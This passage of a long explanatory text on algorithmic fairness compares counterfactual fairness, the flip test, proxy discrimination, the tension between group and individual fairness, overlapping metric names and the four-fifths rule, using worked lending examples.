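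The second insurer still overcharges the 300 calm drivers in group b, who might have chosen another colour if they had belonged to group a. Counterfactual fairness is meant to rule out such treatment.

### Counterfactual fairness

Under the definition by Kusner and colleagues, a decision must stay the same when a person's group changes along with everything it causes. Formally, for every possible decision y and every alternative group a′,

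P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

U stands for background factors that group membership does not affect. The left side is the chance of decision y in the person's actual group, a, and the right side is the chance if the group had been a′. Both sides use the person's actual features as evidence about U.

In the causal diagram below, arrows run from causes to effects, and a lender decides by income alone:

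```
group (A) ───→ income (X) ───→ decision (Ŷ)
                   ↑
           other causes (U)
```

Suppose that income is $40,000 + U in group a but $30,000 + U in group b, because employers discriminate. The lender approves anyone who earns at least $40,000, so it refuses Dana, who belongs to group b and earns $35,000. To test the decision, we first infer Dana's background factors from the known facts, which gives U = $5,000. We then change Dana's group to a, and finally recalculate her income and the lender's decision. Dana would have earned $45,000 and the lender would have approved the loan, so the lender's rule is not counterfactually fair.

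Approving everyone whose U is at least zero would be fair in this sense, because changing a person's group does not change their U. In practice, the lender would use an income cut-off of $40,000 for group a and $30,000 for group b. More generally, any rule passes if it uses only factors that the protected attribute does not affect. Few recorded features meet that condition, so a modeller usually has to estimate hidden factors such as U.

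Kusner and colleagues did this to predict the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students. One model estimated each student's underlying "knowledge" from earlier grades and an entrance exam. Another used the part of those results that race and sex could not explain. The typical prediction error was 0.929 for the first model and 0.918 for the second, compared with 0.873 for an ordinary model and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex.

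They then used the knowledge model to simulate how each student's results would have differed with another race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions of both ordinary models, though less for the one that left out race and sex. Changing sex made little difference, because in the knowledge model sex had little effect on the earlier results. This test assumes that the knowledge model is right.

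#### The flip test

A simpler test changes only the recorded attribute. It requires no causal model, so it is much easier to apply. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call this "causal fairness" in *Fairness Testing*, and Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe the changed record as the person's "counterfactual" counterpart.

The flip test can miss what happened to Dana. If the lender changes the group on Dana's application from b to a but leaves the income at $35,000, it refuses the loan both times and so passes the test. Any model that ignores the protected attribute always passes. The test can therefore detect direct use of the attribute, but not harm that reaches the decision through income or any other feature.

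A counterfactually fair rule can also fail the flip test. The rule based on U approves Dana, whose U is $5,000, but it would refuse someone in group a with the same income, because that person's U is −$5,000.

#### What the criterion asks people to accept

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, and that even experiments on every variable would not show which set is true. They treat the equations as provisional conjectures. Two lenders with the same data could therefore reach different verdicts about Dana.

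Unlike separation, counterfactual fairness can forbid perfectly accurate decisions. If discrimination causes some people in group b to default, the criterion forbids a lender from approving exactly the people who will repay, because those defaulters would have repaid, and so been approved, had they belonged to group a.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, considers whether this helps applicants. A business owner who faces local prejudice is more likely to fail, and a loan does not remove the prejudice. Silva, who helped propose the criterion, suggests that society should share the cost of failure, for instance through public funds or tax incentives for banks. That seems a necessary addition, since otherwise a borrower like Dana bears the risk of a loan that the lender approved partly based on income Dana never earned.

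### Acceptable causes and forbidden proxies

In its basic form, counterfactual fairness treats every causal path from the protected attribute to the decision as unfair. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) gives the modeller two ways to decide which paths are unfair.

A sceptic treats every path from the protected attribute to the decision as suspect unless it passes through a "resolving variable", one that the attribute influences in a way the modeller accepts. Any other path counts as unresolved discrimination. In the Berkeley admissions case, someone who accepts choice of department as an innocent explanation would object only to an effect of sex that does not pass through that choice. This criterion is a causal counterpart of independence when there are no resolving variables, and of separation when the outcome Y is the only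 one.

The benevolent view accepts every path except those that pass through a proxy, such as the name on an application. A model avoids proxy discrimination if changing the proxy would not change the distribution of its scores. Leaving the proxy out of the model is enough only if the proxy affects no other feature. Suppose a certain name lowers an applicant's reference rating by 2 points because referees are biased, and the model adds 3 points to the score for each rating point. If the model ignores the name, the applicant's score is still 6 points lower. To cancel this effect, the model has to add 6 points to the scores of applicants with that name.

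Other researchers use the term "proxy discrimination" differently. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) concludes that it has no single clear definition, because some versions depend on statistical association, some on causal effects and some on intentions.

### Is counterfactual fairness just equal approval rates?

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that counterfactual fairness adds little to independence. It first proves that counterfactually fair predictions satisfy independence if the background factors have the same distribution in every group. In Dana's case, if U has the same distribution in groups a and b, approving everyone whose U is at least zero gives both groups the same approval rate.

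*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for Berkeley, assuming no hidden common causes. On that assumption, the gap in overall admission rates is enough to show that admissions were not counterfactually fair, even if choice of department explains the whole gap.

Rosenblatt and Witter's second theorem goes in the other direction, from independence to counterfactual fairness. They take any predictor that satisfies independence, label its prediction the background factor, and define a new predictor that outputs that factor. The new predictor is counterfactually fair because changing the group doesn't change its output.

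Silva accepts the first result for this basic case but rejects the second, because calling a calculated number a background factor does not make it a real cause that group membership leaves unaffected. Suppose half the people in each group are of a type that would earn a high income in group a and a low one in group b, and the other half are of the opposite type. A lender that approves high earners approves 50% of each group, so independence holds. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group, so the rule is not counterfactually fair. The data would look the same if group membership had no effect on anyone's income, but the rule would then be counterfactually fair.

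Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a predictor can satisfy independence and still fail counterfactual fairness under a given causal model. Their theorem covers cases where the analyst may choose the model. Silva seems right that choosing the model defeats the purpose of counterfactual fairness, which is meant to describe how group membership affects people in the actual world. The first theorem is still useful to auditors because, where its assumptions hold, unequal approval rates prove that a rule is not counterfactually fair. Equal rates are not enough to show that a rule is fair in this sense.

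Rosenblatt and Witter also compared methods on law school, health care and loan data. Two simple methods, which give each group the same distribution of predictions and preserve the ranking within each group, did better on fairness, accuracy and speed than three methods they attribute to Kusner and colleagues. Silva objects that one of the three was fairness through unawareness, which counterfactual fairness was designed to replace. Rosenblatt and Witter had substituted it for a method that requires features unaffected by race or sex, because such features hardly ever exist.

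### Whether race or sex can be a cause

Another objection is that it makes no sense to ask what would have happened if a person's race had been different. Race involves ancestry, appearance, upbringing and how other people behave, and no single intervention could change them all. Rosenblatt and Witter cite Kasirzadeh and Smart, who argue that counterfactual fairness may require an incoherent theory of social categories.

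Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing someone's race" is shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Experiments that vary the names on job applications change one of these, the race an employer perceives. Kilbertus and colleagues avoid much of the problem by intervening on proxies such as names instead of on race itself.

The reply shows that some causal questions about race make sense, but a modeller still has to choose among them. If Dana had merely applied for the loan under a different name, Dana's income would still have been $35,000. If employers had treated Dana as a member of group a for years, it would have been $45,000. The lender's rule is counterfactually fair under the first change but not the second, so a claim of counterfactual fairness means little until the modeller specifies the change.

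### Why surveys classify these criteria differently

Surveys disagree about where these criteria belong because some sort them by whom they compare and others by what an auditor has to know.

| Criterion | What the auditor examines | Causal model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup fairness and multicalibration | Statistics for many overlapping groups | No |
| Unawareness | The model's inputs | No |
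| Flip test | One person's decision under two recorded attributes | No |
| Counterfactual fairness | One person's actual and counterfactual decisions | Yes |
| No unresolved discrimination | Causal paths from the attribute to the decision | Yes |
| No proxy discrimination | The distribution of scores after a change to the proxy | Yes, unless an experiment is possible |

Chen and colleagues use only two families of criteria and place unawareness, the flip test and counterfactual fairness under individual fairness. They point out that the flip test and counterfactual fairness can be special cases of treating similar people similarly, depending on the similarity metric. A metric that compares only unprotected features gives the flip test, and one that compares people across counterfactual worlds gives counterfactual fairness. According to Benítez-Peña and colleagues, a 2025 survey by Gao and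 colleagues makes causal fairness a third family. This better accommodates proxy discrimination, a criterion that is causal but concerns a whole population.

Subgroup fairness is hard to classify as a group or individual definition because it depends on how finely the auditor divides people. Kearns and colleagues call it a middle ground and observe that meritocratic fairness can be seen as requiring equal false positive rates across groups of one person each.

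## Whether group and individual fairness conflict

Many researchers believe that a decision maker can improve group fairness only by reducing individual fairness, and vice versa. Others think the apparent conflict comes from unstated assumptions about who counts as similar. The dispute is mostly about independence, the group criterion that requires equal approval rates.

### The argument for conflict

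The argument has four premises:

1. Approval rates must be equal across groups.
2. A decision maker must treat people similarly if they are similar for the task.
3. The similarity metric ignores group membership.
4. The groups differ in the features that the metric measures.

Suppose groups a and b are equally large. Scores in group a are spread evenly between 0.30 and 0.80, and scores in group b between 0.20 and 0.70. With a cut-off of 0.50 for everyone, a lender approves 60% of group a and 40% of group b. It can approve 50% of each by using a cut-off of 0.55 for group a and 0.45 for group b. But if two applicants from different groups both score 0.50, the lender refuses the one in group a and approves the one in group b. These applicants are identical under a metric based on the score alone, so by that metric the lender has violated individual fairness.

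Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, gives the example of an employer who adjusts a hiring model that favoured men. A man who is refused an interview might then point to women with very similar qualifications who got one. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, report the same problem with the court tool COMPAS, where group-specific cut-offs would treat defendants with equal scores differently.

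Group and individual fairness do not conflict if the groups are alike in the features that matter to the decision. *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (2025) presents the two as complementary, using an example with six loan applicants, a protected attribute that should not affect the decision, and an essential attribute that should. Suppose each group has three applicants, two of whom have the essential attribute. The lender can satisfy both criteria by approving everyone who has it. If only one applicant in the second group had the attribute, the same policy would give approval rates of 67% and 33%.

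The four premises are consistent even when the groups differ, because a lender could give everyone a 50% chance of a loan. The argument works only if the lender also favours higher scores. In the example, applicants who score above 0.70 are all in group a, and those who score below 0.30 are all in group b. A rule based only on the score gives the groups equal approval rates only if these two sets of applicants have the same average chance of a loan. If a higher score never lowers anyone's chance, everyone must have the same chance.

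### How far apart the groups are

Dwork and colleagues worked out how large a gap in approval rates individual fairness allows. Their answer uses the earthmover distance, which treats each group's distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least average distance needed to reshape one pile into the other. If no two people are more than 1 apart under the metric, they prove that

largest possible gap in approval rates = earthmover distance between the groups.

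In the example, adding 0.10 to every score in group b reproduces the scores in group a. If the metric is the difference between two people's scores, the earthmover distance is therefore 0.10, and no rule that satisfies individual fairness can have a gap above 10 percentage points. An individually fair lottery that gives each applicant a chance of approval equal to their score reaches this limit, with average approval rates of 55% in group a and 45% in group b. Individual fairness rules out cut-offs like the single one at 0.50, which had a gap of 20 points. Replacing that cut-off with the lottery would halve the gap between the groups.

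The size of the gap depends on which features are admissible. *FairBED* (2026), a paper on choosing what data to collect, finds a similar bound and concludes that choosing the admissible features involves a trade-off. Admitting more features strengthens individual fairness but also brings in any group disparities in those features.

When groups are far apart, individual fairness may do little for the worse-off group. In an example adapted from Dwork and colleagues, 100 of 1,000 people belong to a minority, and the metric divides everyone into people with high and low credit scores. The low scorers are 90 members of the minority and 90 of the other 900 people. A prejudiced lender could show all the low scorers an advertisement so hostile that they take their business elsewhere. This would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of everyone else while still treating similar people alike.

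For such cases, Dwork and colleagues propose a compromise that requires nearly equal approval rates and keeps the similarity condition within each group, but relaxes it between groups. It works in three steps:

1. Match members of the minority to members of the majority so that the two distributions line up, keeping the average distance between matched people as small as possible.
2. Find the best rule for the majority, counting the lender's gains and losses on the matched minority members too.
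3. Give each minority member the average treatment of the people matched to them.

If group b is the minority, an applicant in group b who scores 0.50 is matched to one in group a who scores 0.60. Suppose the lender gives people in group a a chance of approval equal to their score. The applicant in group b then gets a 60% chance, while someone in group a with the same score gets 50%. Both groups average 55%. Equalizing approval rates this way creates a 10-point difference between people with the same score, which is again the earthmover distance. The matching also discourages a lender from equalizing the rates by choosing the wrong people in the minority, because it matches strong applicants in one group to strong applicants in the other.

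### Why the correction depends on group membership

Benítez-Peña and colleagues illustrate the argument for conflict with a lender that wants to correct an existing model's scores. They argue that if the scores depend on group membership, any correction that makes them independent of it must itself depend on group membership. Some people with the same original score will then get different corrected scores. The metric puts these people at distance zero, so individual fairness allows no difference between their corrected scores, however much it allows between other people's.

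The claim is too broad as stated, because giving everybody the same score also achieves independence. Xu and Strohmer (2024) prove in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* that, under mild conditions, the claim does hold for the correction that changes the scores least. In the example, this correction lowers every score in group a by 0.05 and raises every score in group b by 0.05. Scores in both groups then range from 0.25 to 0.75, and a single cut-off of 0.50 has the same effect as the two original cut-offs.

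A partial correction also fails. If the lender makes only half the correction, two applicants who both started at 0.50 end up at 0.475 and 0.525. Adding random noise does not help if the noise has the same distribution in both groups.

The proof assumes that the metric does not depend on group membership. Benítez-Peña and colleagues define similarity using only the features other than the protected attribute, and Xu and Strohmer use the original score when they analyse the correction. Applicants then count as similar if their original scores are close, even though the lender may be correcting those scores because they seem biased. If the metric instead equated a score of 0.55 in group a with 0.45 in group b, the correction would satisfy individual fairness, because both applicants end up at 0.50.

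Xu and Strohmer describe this as a choice between "absolute" similarity, which compares people's positions in the whole population, and "relative" similarity, which compares their positions within their own groups. A score of 0.50 is higher than 40% of the scores in group a and 60% of those in group b, so two applicants with that score, one from each group, are similar in the absolute sense but not in the relative one.

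Xu and Strohmer also consider a looser form of individual fairness that allows small differences even between people with identical features. It requires that if two people are less than ε apart, their results differ by less than δ. If the correction changes nobody's score by more than L, it satisfies this condition whenever

δ ≥ ε + 2L.

With L = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the lender needs a δ of at least 0.11 to make the full correction. With a δ of 0.06, it can always make half the correction. Half the correction is a useful compromise when the lender uses the score directly, for example to set an interest rate. It offers less protection when the lender applies a cut-off, because a small difference in scores can then lead to opposite decisions.

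### A metric that corrects for disadvantage

Binns argues that group and individual fairness do not really conflict, because the similarity metric can take group membership into account. People often defend group fairness with the egalitarian principle that nobody should be worse off because of circumstances outside their control. Binns points out that a similarity metric can express the same principle. For instance, an admissions office might judge that an applicant who took an exam in a second language is better qualified than one who got the same score in their first language.

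In Binns's main example, a college believes that adversity costs one group 100 points on an admissions test, and makes up for the loss. The second university in Fleisher's comparison similarly adds points to black applicants' scores. Dwork and colleagues had already allowed for such adjustments, and suggested looking for the metric closest to the original under which the groups are near each other.

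In the lending example, suppose the metric adds 0.10 to every score in group b before comparing people. The earthmover distance between the groups falls to zero, so every rule that satisfies individual fairness also gives equal approval rates. A single cut-off of 0.50 violates individual fairness, because it approves a person in group a who scores 0.55 and refuses an equally qualified person in group b who scores 0.45. The group-specific cut-offs treat these two alike.

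Binns therefore locates the conflict between beliefs about why groups differ, each of which can be expressed through either kind of measure.

| Belief about the gap between groups | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| It results from personal choices | Metric without adjustment | Equal calibration |
| It results from unjust social structures | Metric adjusted for group membership | Equal approval rates |

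On this view, an unadjusted metric conflicts with equal approval rates, and an adjusted metric conflicts with equal calibration, because in each case the metric and the group criterion rest on different beliefs.

People who lose out can object to individual fairness measures as well as group ones. Binns imagines a bank whose records show that women repay less often than men, partly because clerks were more lenient about men's deadlines. If the bank adjusts its metric to account for this leniency, a man may still object that he lost a loan to a "less qualified" woman, as he might if the bank approved men and women at equal rates.

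Binns argues persuasively that group and individual measures can share a motive, but they are not interchangeable. The careless employer and the redlining bank described earlier can each satisfy a group measure in the table while violating the individual measure beside it.

The reply also works fully only if the adjustment closes the whole gap. Suppose the lender believes that injustice explains 0.04 of the 0.10 difference in scores. After the adjustment, the groups are still 0.06 apart, and equal approval rates would require treating some people differently although the adjusted metric counts them as the same. A college that still wanted equal rates for another reason, such as a more diverse student body, would face a real conflict between group and individual fairness. Wu and colleagues mention diversity as a possible ground for compromising individual fairness.

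### Individual justice in law

Defenders of individual fairness might reply that using an adjusted metric still means judging people by their group, when they deserve to be judged as individuals. Binns connects this idea to a legal principle of individual justice, known in German law as *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit* (justice in the particular case). It requires a decision maker to assess each person on their own circumstances instead of applying generalisations from earlier cases.

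A model that satisfies individual fairness does not judge each person on their own circumstances, because it gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features. Suppose two applicants each missed three payments, one through carelessness and the other because of a bank's error. If the data contain only the number of missed payments, the model cannot distinguish them. Binns concludes that individual fairness is a form of group generalisation, where each group consists of people who share the same features.

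Adding more features makes a model's generalisations finer but does not remove them. Individual justice is therefore a poor reason to prefer individual fairness to group fairness. It better supports letting a person consider facts that the model leaves out, or making the decision without a model.

### Two assumptions about the data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace such disagreements to beliefs about qualities that decision makers care about but nobody can observe. They distinguish these qualities from the recorded features that stand in for them and from the decisions. For example, a college may want students with perseverance but have only applicants' answers to a survey about it.

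One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the recorded features closely reflect people's real qualities. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups have similar qualities and that differences in the records come from bias. Friedler and colleagues show that a decision maker can guarantee similar treatment of people with similar qualities only under the first assumption, because people who have similar records may not be alike if the records are distorted. Methods that aim to equalize treatment between groups rely on the second.

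*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that when recorded outcomes differ between groups, the assumption that the groups are equal contradicts the assumption that the records are accurate. Both assumptions can be false, because the real gap may be smaller than the recorded one. Binns adds that the group with the worse record might even be better qualified. We cannot tell from the records alone which of these possibilities is true.

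Binns equates these assumptions with the distinction between personal choice and unjust structures, but the two don't always match in lending. If clerks overlooked men's late payments, the records understate how reliable women are compared with men, and correcting them should improve the bank's predictions. Binns also mentions that women are more likely to be single parents with unpredictable expenses. This may make some women more likely to default, so the records could be accurate even though the disadvantage is unjust. Adjusting the metric would then lead the bank to approve riskier loans. People who agree that the gap is unjust may still disagree about whether the bank should take on that risk.

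Friedler and colleagues also disagree with Binns about how the two families of criteria relate, writing in a 2021 version of *The (Im)possibility of Fairness* that group and individual notions "reflect fundamentally different underlying goals". Binns's position seems more convincing, because Friedler and colleagues themselves define similarity by people's real qualities. Someone who thinks the records are biased can still aim to treat similar people similarly, using an adjusted metric to estimate who is similar.

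### Methods that pursue both aims

Benítez-Peña and colleagues reviewed 16 works that address both group and individual fairness, including those by Dwork and colleagues and by Binns. Most of the methods act during training. They typically add one penalty for differences between groups and another for treating similar people differently, and the developer sets the weight of each penalty. The review reports that adjusting the weights can sometimes improve both kinds of fairness. It also cites a 2022 thesis by Wanying Zhou with experimental evidence that improving group fairness can worsen individual fairness.

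In one of the reviewed experiments, Xu and Strohmer predicted the grades of 20,454 law students and the crime rates of 1,994 American communities. They compared white and non-white students, and compared communities where more than 30% of residents were African American with the rest. They then moved the groups' predictions towards a common distribution and calculated how far the predictions could move while still satisfying the looser form of individual fairness.

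They could guarantee removing 30%, 60% or 90% of the gap between the groups, depending on how much difference they tolerated between similar people. These percentages follow directly from the chosen tolerances, so they do not show that the conflict is mild. With a linear model of law school grades, removing 30% of the gap meant that predictions for students with identical features could differ by up to about 0.58 on the model's grade scale, and removing 90% raised that limit to about 1.73. These limits are worst cases based on the most extreme predictions. Most students' predictions would probably differ by much less, but the guarantee is weak.

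Another option is to loosen the group criterion. Wu and colleagues suggest keeping differences in false negative rates within a small tolerance instead of requiring exact equality. A similar tolerance for approval rates could resolve the conflict in the lending example. If the lender accepted a gap of 10 percentage points, it could use the lottery based on scores, which fully satisfies individual fairness.

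The evidence on combined methods comes from a few datasets. Nine of the 16 works use German Credit, whose sex variable is unreliable, and most of the others use Adult or COMPAS. Only 56% of the methods have public code, which makes the results harder to check. Most methods also assume that the developer knows everyone's protected attribute during training, although many organisations do not have this information or may not be allowed to use it.

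## Why the same criterion has several names

Some of the disagreement about group and individual fairness comes from vocabulary. "Group fairness" can mean a family of criteria or only equal approval rates, so a proof that group fairness conflicts with individual fairness may not apply to equal error rates or equal predictive values. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 109 fairness metrics, but Barocas and colleagues hold that the statistical criteria reduce to essentially three: independence, separation and sufficiency.

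The table below combines two lists of names. *Classification* ends with a dictionary that matches 19 names to the nearest of the three criteria and marks each as equivalent to that criterion or a relaxation of it. Verma and Rubin give more names for many of the same conditions.

| Name | Nearest criterion | Relation | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, statistical parity, group fairness, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking | Independence | Equivalent | Approval rates |
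| Conditional statistical parity | Independence | Relaxed | Approval rates among people with the same legitimate factors |
| Darlington's criterion 4 | Independence | Relaxed | Average scores |
| Equalized odds, avoiding disparate mistreatment, conditional procedure accuracy | Separation | Equivalent | True and false positive rates |
| Equal opportunity, false negative error rate balance | Separation | Relaxed | True positive rates |
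| Predictive equality, false positive error rate balance | Separation | Relaxed | False positive rates |
| Balance for the positive class | Separation | Relaxed | Average scores of people with the good outcome |
| Balance for the negative class | Separation | Relaxed | Average scores of people with the bad outcome |
| Equalized correlations, Darlington's criterion 3 | Separation | Relaxed | Average scores, after a linear adjustment for the outcome |
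| Conditional use accuracy | Sufficiency | Equivalent | Positive and negative predictive values |
| Calibration within groups, test-fairness, matching conditional frequencies | Sufficiency | Equivalent | Rates of the good outcome at each score |
| Predictive parity, outcome test | Sufficiency | Relaxed | Positive predictive values |
| Cleary model, Darlington's criterion 1 | Sufficiency | Relaxed | Average outcomes, after a linear adjustment for the score |
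| Darlington's criterion 2 (Thorndike's) | Sufficiency | Relaxed | Number of approvals relative to number of good outcomes |

A criterion described as a relaxation of another is not always logically weaker. The dictionary lists conditional statistical parity as a relaxation of independence, but independence can hold when conditional statistical parity fails. Suppose a lender approves 50% of each group, so independence holds. Half of group a and three quarters of group b have high incomes. The lender approves 80% of the high earners in group a, 60% of those in group b, and 20% of low earners in both. If income is the legitimate factor, conditional statistical parity fails because high earners in the two groups have different approval rates.

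A few criteria do not belong in the table. Overall accuracy equality requires the same share of correct decisions in each group, and treatment equality requires the same ratio of false negatives to false positives. Kilbertus writes that all such criteria can be assigned "in spirit" to one of the three, but these two fit poorly. A lender that approved 90% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in both groups would satisfy separation. If 60% of group a and 30% of group b repaid, its decisions would be correct for 78% of group a and 69% of group b.

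### Parallel work

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds in 2016. In 2017, Zafar and colleagues independently published the same condition, which they called avoiding "disparate mistreatment", and Berk and colleagues called it conditional procedure accuracy equality.

"Disparate mistreatment" describes a harm, and the goal is to avoid it. Verma and Rubin drop the word "avoiding" and list "disparate mistreatment" as another name for equalized odds, so a fair model "satisfies" disparate mistreatment. The same problem occurs with "causal discrimination", their name for the flip test, which a model satisfies by not discriminating.

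### Fifty years of test fairness

Other names arose when researchers defined a criterion without knowing that someone already had. Hutchinson and Mitchell traced many of these repetitions in their 2019 history of fairness in educational and employment testing.

T. Anne Cleary studied whether an admissions test predicted the college grades of black and white students equally well. A test passes Cleary's criterion, first published in 1966, if knowing a student's group does not improve a linear prediction of grades from test scores. For example, the test fails if students who score 500 average a college grade of 2.8 in one group and 2.5 in the other. Cleary's criterion follows from sufficiency, which requires the whole distribution of outcomes at each score to match between groups.

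In 1971 Einhorn and Bass considered equal positive predictive values for employment tests, the condition that Chouldechova named predictive parity 45 years later. Robert Thorndike's criterion, also from 1971, requires the number of people selected from each group to equal the number who would succeed. The lender in the original example approves 560 people in group a, where 600 would repay, and 380 in group b, where 300 would. To meet Thorndike's criterion, it would have to approve 600 people in group a and 300 in group b. Approvals are true positives plus false positives, and repayers are true positives plus false negatives, so the criterion is met when each group has as many false positives as false negatives.

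The dictionary places Darlington's version of this criterion under sufficiency, but the same chapter's notes call Thorndike's criterion incomparable to sufficiency in general. The notes seem right. Suppose that in both groups, 80% of approved applicants and 20% of refused applicants would repay. Sufficiency holds, but the lender must be approving 667 people in group a and 167 in group b, which fails Thorndike's test.

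Richard Darlington, also in 1971, expressed four criteria through correlations. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Each criterion fixes the correlation between the score R and group membership A, given the correlation of each with the outcome Y. The last column assumes that the correlation with the outcome is 0.3 for group membership and 0.6 for the score.

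| Criterion | Required correlation of score and group | Value in the example |
|---|---|---:|
| 1. Cleary's, related to sufficiency | r(A, Y) / r(R, Y) | 0.50 |
| 2. Thorndike's | r(A, Y) | 0.30 |
| 3. Related to separation | r(A, Y) × r(R, Y) | 0.18 |
| 4. Related to independence | 0 | 0 |

The four values differ whenever the groups' outcomes differ and the score is useful but imperfect. Darlington therefore had a version of the impossibility results for correlations more than four decades before the COMPAS dispute. In 2017, Woodworth and colleagues called the third criterion "equalized correlations" in their work on learning predictors that satisfy separation.

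Equal true and false positive rates also date back to at least 1978, when Mary Lewis reviewed them, along with equal positive predictive values, in a report on test fairness for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

### One name for several criteria

A single name can also have more than one meaning. Verma and Rubin define group fairness as equal approval rates, as does the dictionary in *Classification*. But *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the AIF360 toolkit, uses the term for any goal of similar treatment or outcomes across groups. The lender in the original example violates group fairness in the narrow sense but might satisfy it in the broad sense, because its error rates are equal.

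"Predictive parity" usually means equal positive predictive values, but Kilbertus uses it for equal positive and negative predictive values together, which is full sufficiency. "Predictive equality" means equal false positive rates, which is part of separation. The lender's false positive rate is 20% in both groups, so a reader who confuses the two terms could conclude that the lender satisfies predictive parity, even though its positive predictive values are 85.7% and 63.2%.

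"Calibration" can mean either calibration by group, which is a strict condition, or sufficiency, which is looser. Verma and Rubin list "calibration" as a name for the looser condition and call the strict one "well-calibration". Kilbertus also applies the word to yes-or-no predictions. A calibrated score can produce decisions with unequal predictive values, so a developer and an auditor could disagree about whether the same system is calibrated.

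A criterion can even share its name with a method. Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness*, the documentation for the Jurity toolkit, describes equalized odds as a way to mitigate bias. The name may be used for both because Hardt and colleagues proposed the criterion along with a post-processing method.

### "Disparate impact" and the four-fifths rule

Computer scientists borrowed some of their terms from American discrimination law. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, distinguish three current meanings of "disparate impact": a body of law, a finding by a court or regulator that someone has broken that law, and a metric in machine learning.

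The metric comes from an employment guideline called the four-fifths rule. Federal enforcement agencies generally see evidence of disparate impact when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. In 2015 Feldman and colleagues adapted the rule to datasets, saying that a dataset has disparate impact if the minority's rate of good outcomes divided by the majority's is at most 0.8.

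Watkins and colleagues object to this translation because the definition treats evidence as a conclusion, applies an employment rule to every kind of decision, and compares each group's selection rate with the majority's instead of with the highest rate of any group. Suppose an employer selects 50% of applicants from the majority, 45% from a second group and 60% from a third. The second group's rate is 0.9 times the majority's, which passes the metric, but only 0.75 times the highest rate, which fails the agencies' rule.

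A court case involves more than a ratio. The parties must first agree on whom to compare. To assess the hiring of women as firefighters in Brooklyn, for example, one could use the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. The parties then need a suitable statistical test. If the test shows a significant disparity, the employer can still defend its practice as a business necessity. In lending, a regulator may ask whether an equally useful but less discriminatory model exists.

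Watkins and colleagues report that courts give more weight to statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule. A possible reason is that the rule ignores sample size. It flags an employer that hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, a ratio of 0.6, even though chance could easily explain the gap. It does not flag an employer that hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, a ratio of 0.84, although that gap is almost certainly not due to chance.

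In February 2022 Watkins and colleagues examined seven fairness toolkits, which together had at least 600,000 downloads. Six suggested an 80% threshold. Among them, Aequitas also applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, such as false positive rates, which the guideline does not support. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold and called the measure a ratio of selection rates, but one data scientist who found no threshold there still took the 80% figure from AIF360.

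*Group Fairness Metrics*, a tutorial that uses Fairlearn, describes demographic parity as only "very loosely inspired" by American and European discrimination law and warns that meeting it does not imply legal compliance. But in 2026, Luo and colleagues still presented a minimum ratio of 80% as an example of a legal mandate.

"Disparate impact" is also imprecise as a technical term. Kilbertus notes that researchers use it for the ratio of approval rates, but sometimes for the difference between them or for any unequal outcome that arises without direct use of the protected attribute. Watkins and colleagues want the field to stop using the term for the metric. "Ratio of approval rates" would be an easy replacement, since it is only slightly longer and nobody would mistake it for a legal conclusion.

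### Which outcome counts as positive

Names such as "false positive" depend on which outcome the author codes as 1. In medicine and criminal justice, "positive" usually means that the test indicated the bad outcome. The false positives ProPublica objected to in COMPAS were people who were labeled higher risk but did not reoffend. If 1 stands for the good outcome instead, these people are false negatives, and the complaint is about equal opportunity.

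The change of coding swaps the measures in pairs.

| If the good outcome is 1 | If the bad outcome is 1 |
|---|---|
| True positive rate | True negative rate |
| False positive rate | False negative rate |
| Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |

Separation and sufficiency stay the same when the lender swaps which outcome it codes as 1, because each requires both rates in a pair to be equal across groups. Their relaxed versions require only one of the two rates to be equal, so the swap changes them. For example, predictive parity compares 85.7% in group a with 63.2% in group b if the lender codes repayment as 1, but 72.7% with 90.3% if it codes default as 1. The criterion fails either way, but the group with the higher value changes from a to b.

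Equal opportunity has a similar ambiguity. Kilbertus defines it as equal false negative rates if 1 is the desirable outcome and as equal false positive rates if 0 is. Both versions are meant to protect people who deserve a good decision from being refused one. Always defining it as equal true positive rates, whatever the coding, may protect the wrong people. For example, if a lender's model codes default as 1, equal true positive rates mean that the lender identifies defaulters equally well in both groups.

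Bellamy and colleagues avoid the word "positive" by having users of AIF360 specify a "favorable label", such as receiving a loan or not being arrested. This is clearer, though the user still has to enter the right value.

### A criterion and the number that measures it

A criterion either holds or fails, but auditors usually want to know how far a system is from meeting it. Separation involves two gaps, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates, so an auditor who wants a single number has to combine them. Toolkits combine the gaps in different ways but give the results similar names.

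AIF360 offers the average odds difference, which is

(FPR gap + TPR gap) / 2,

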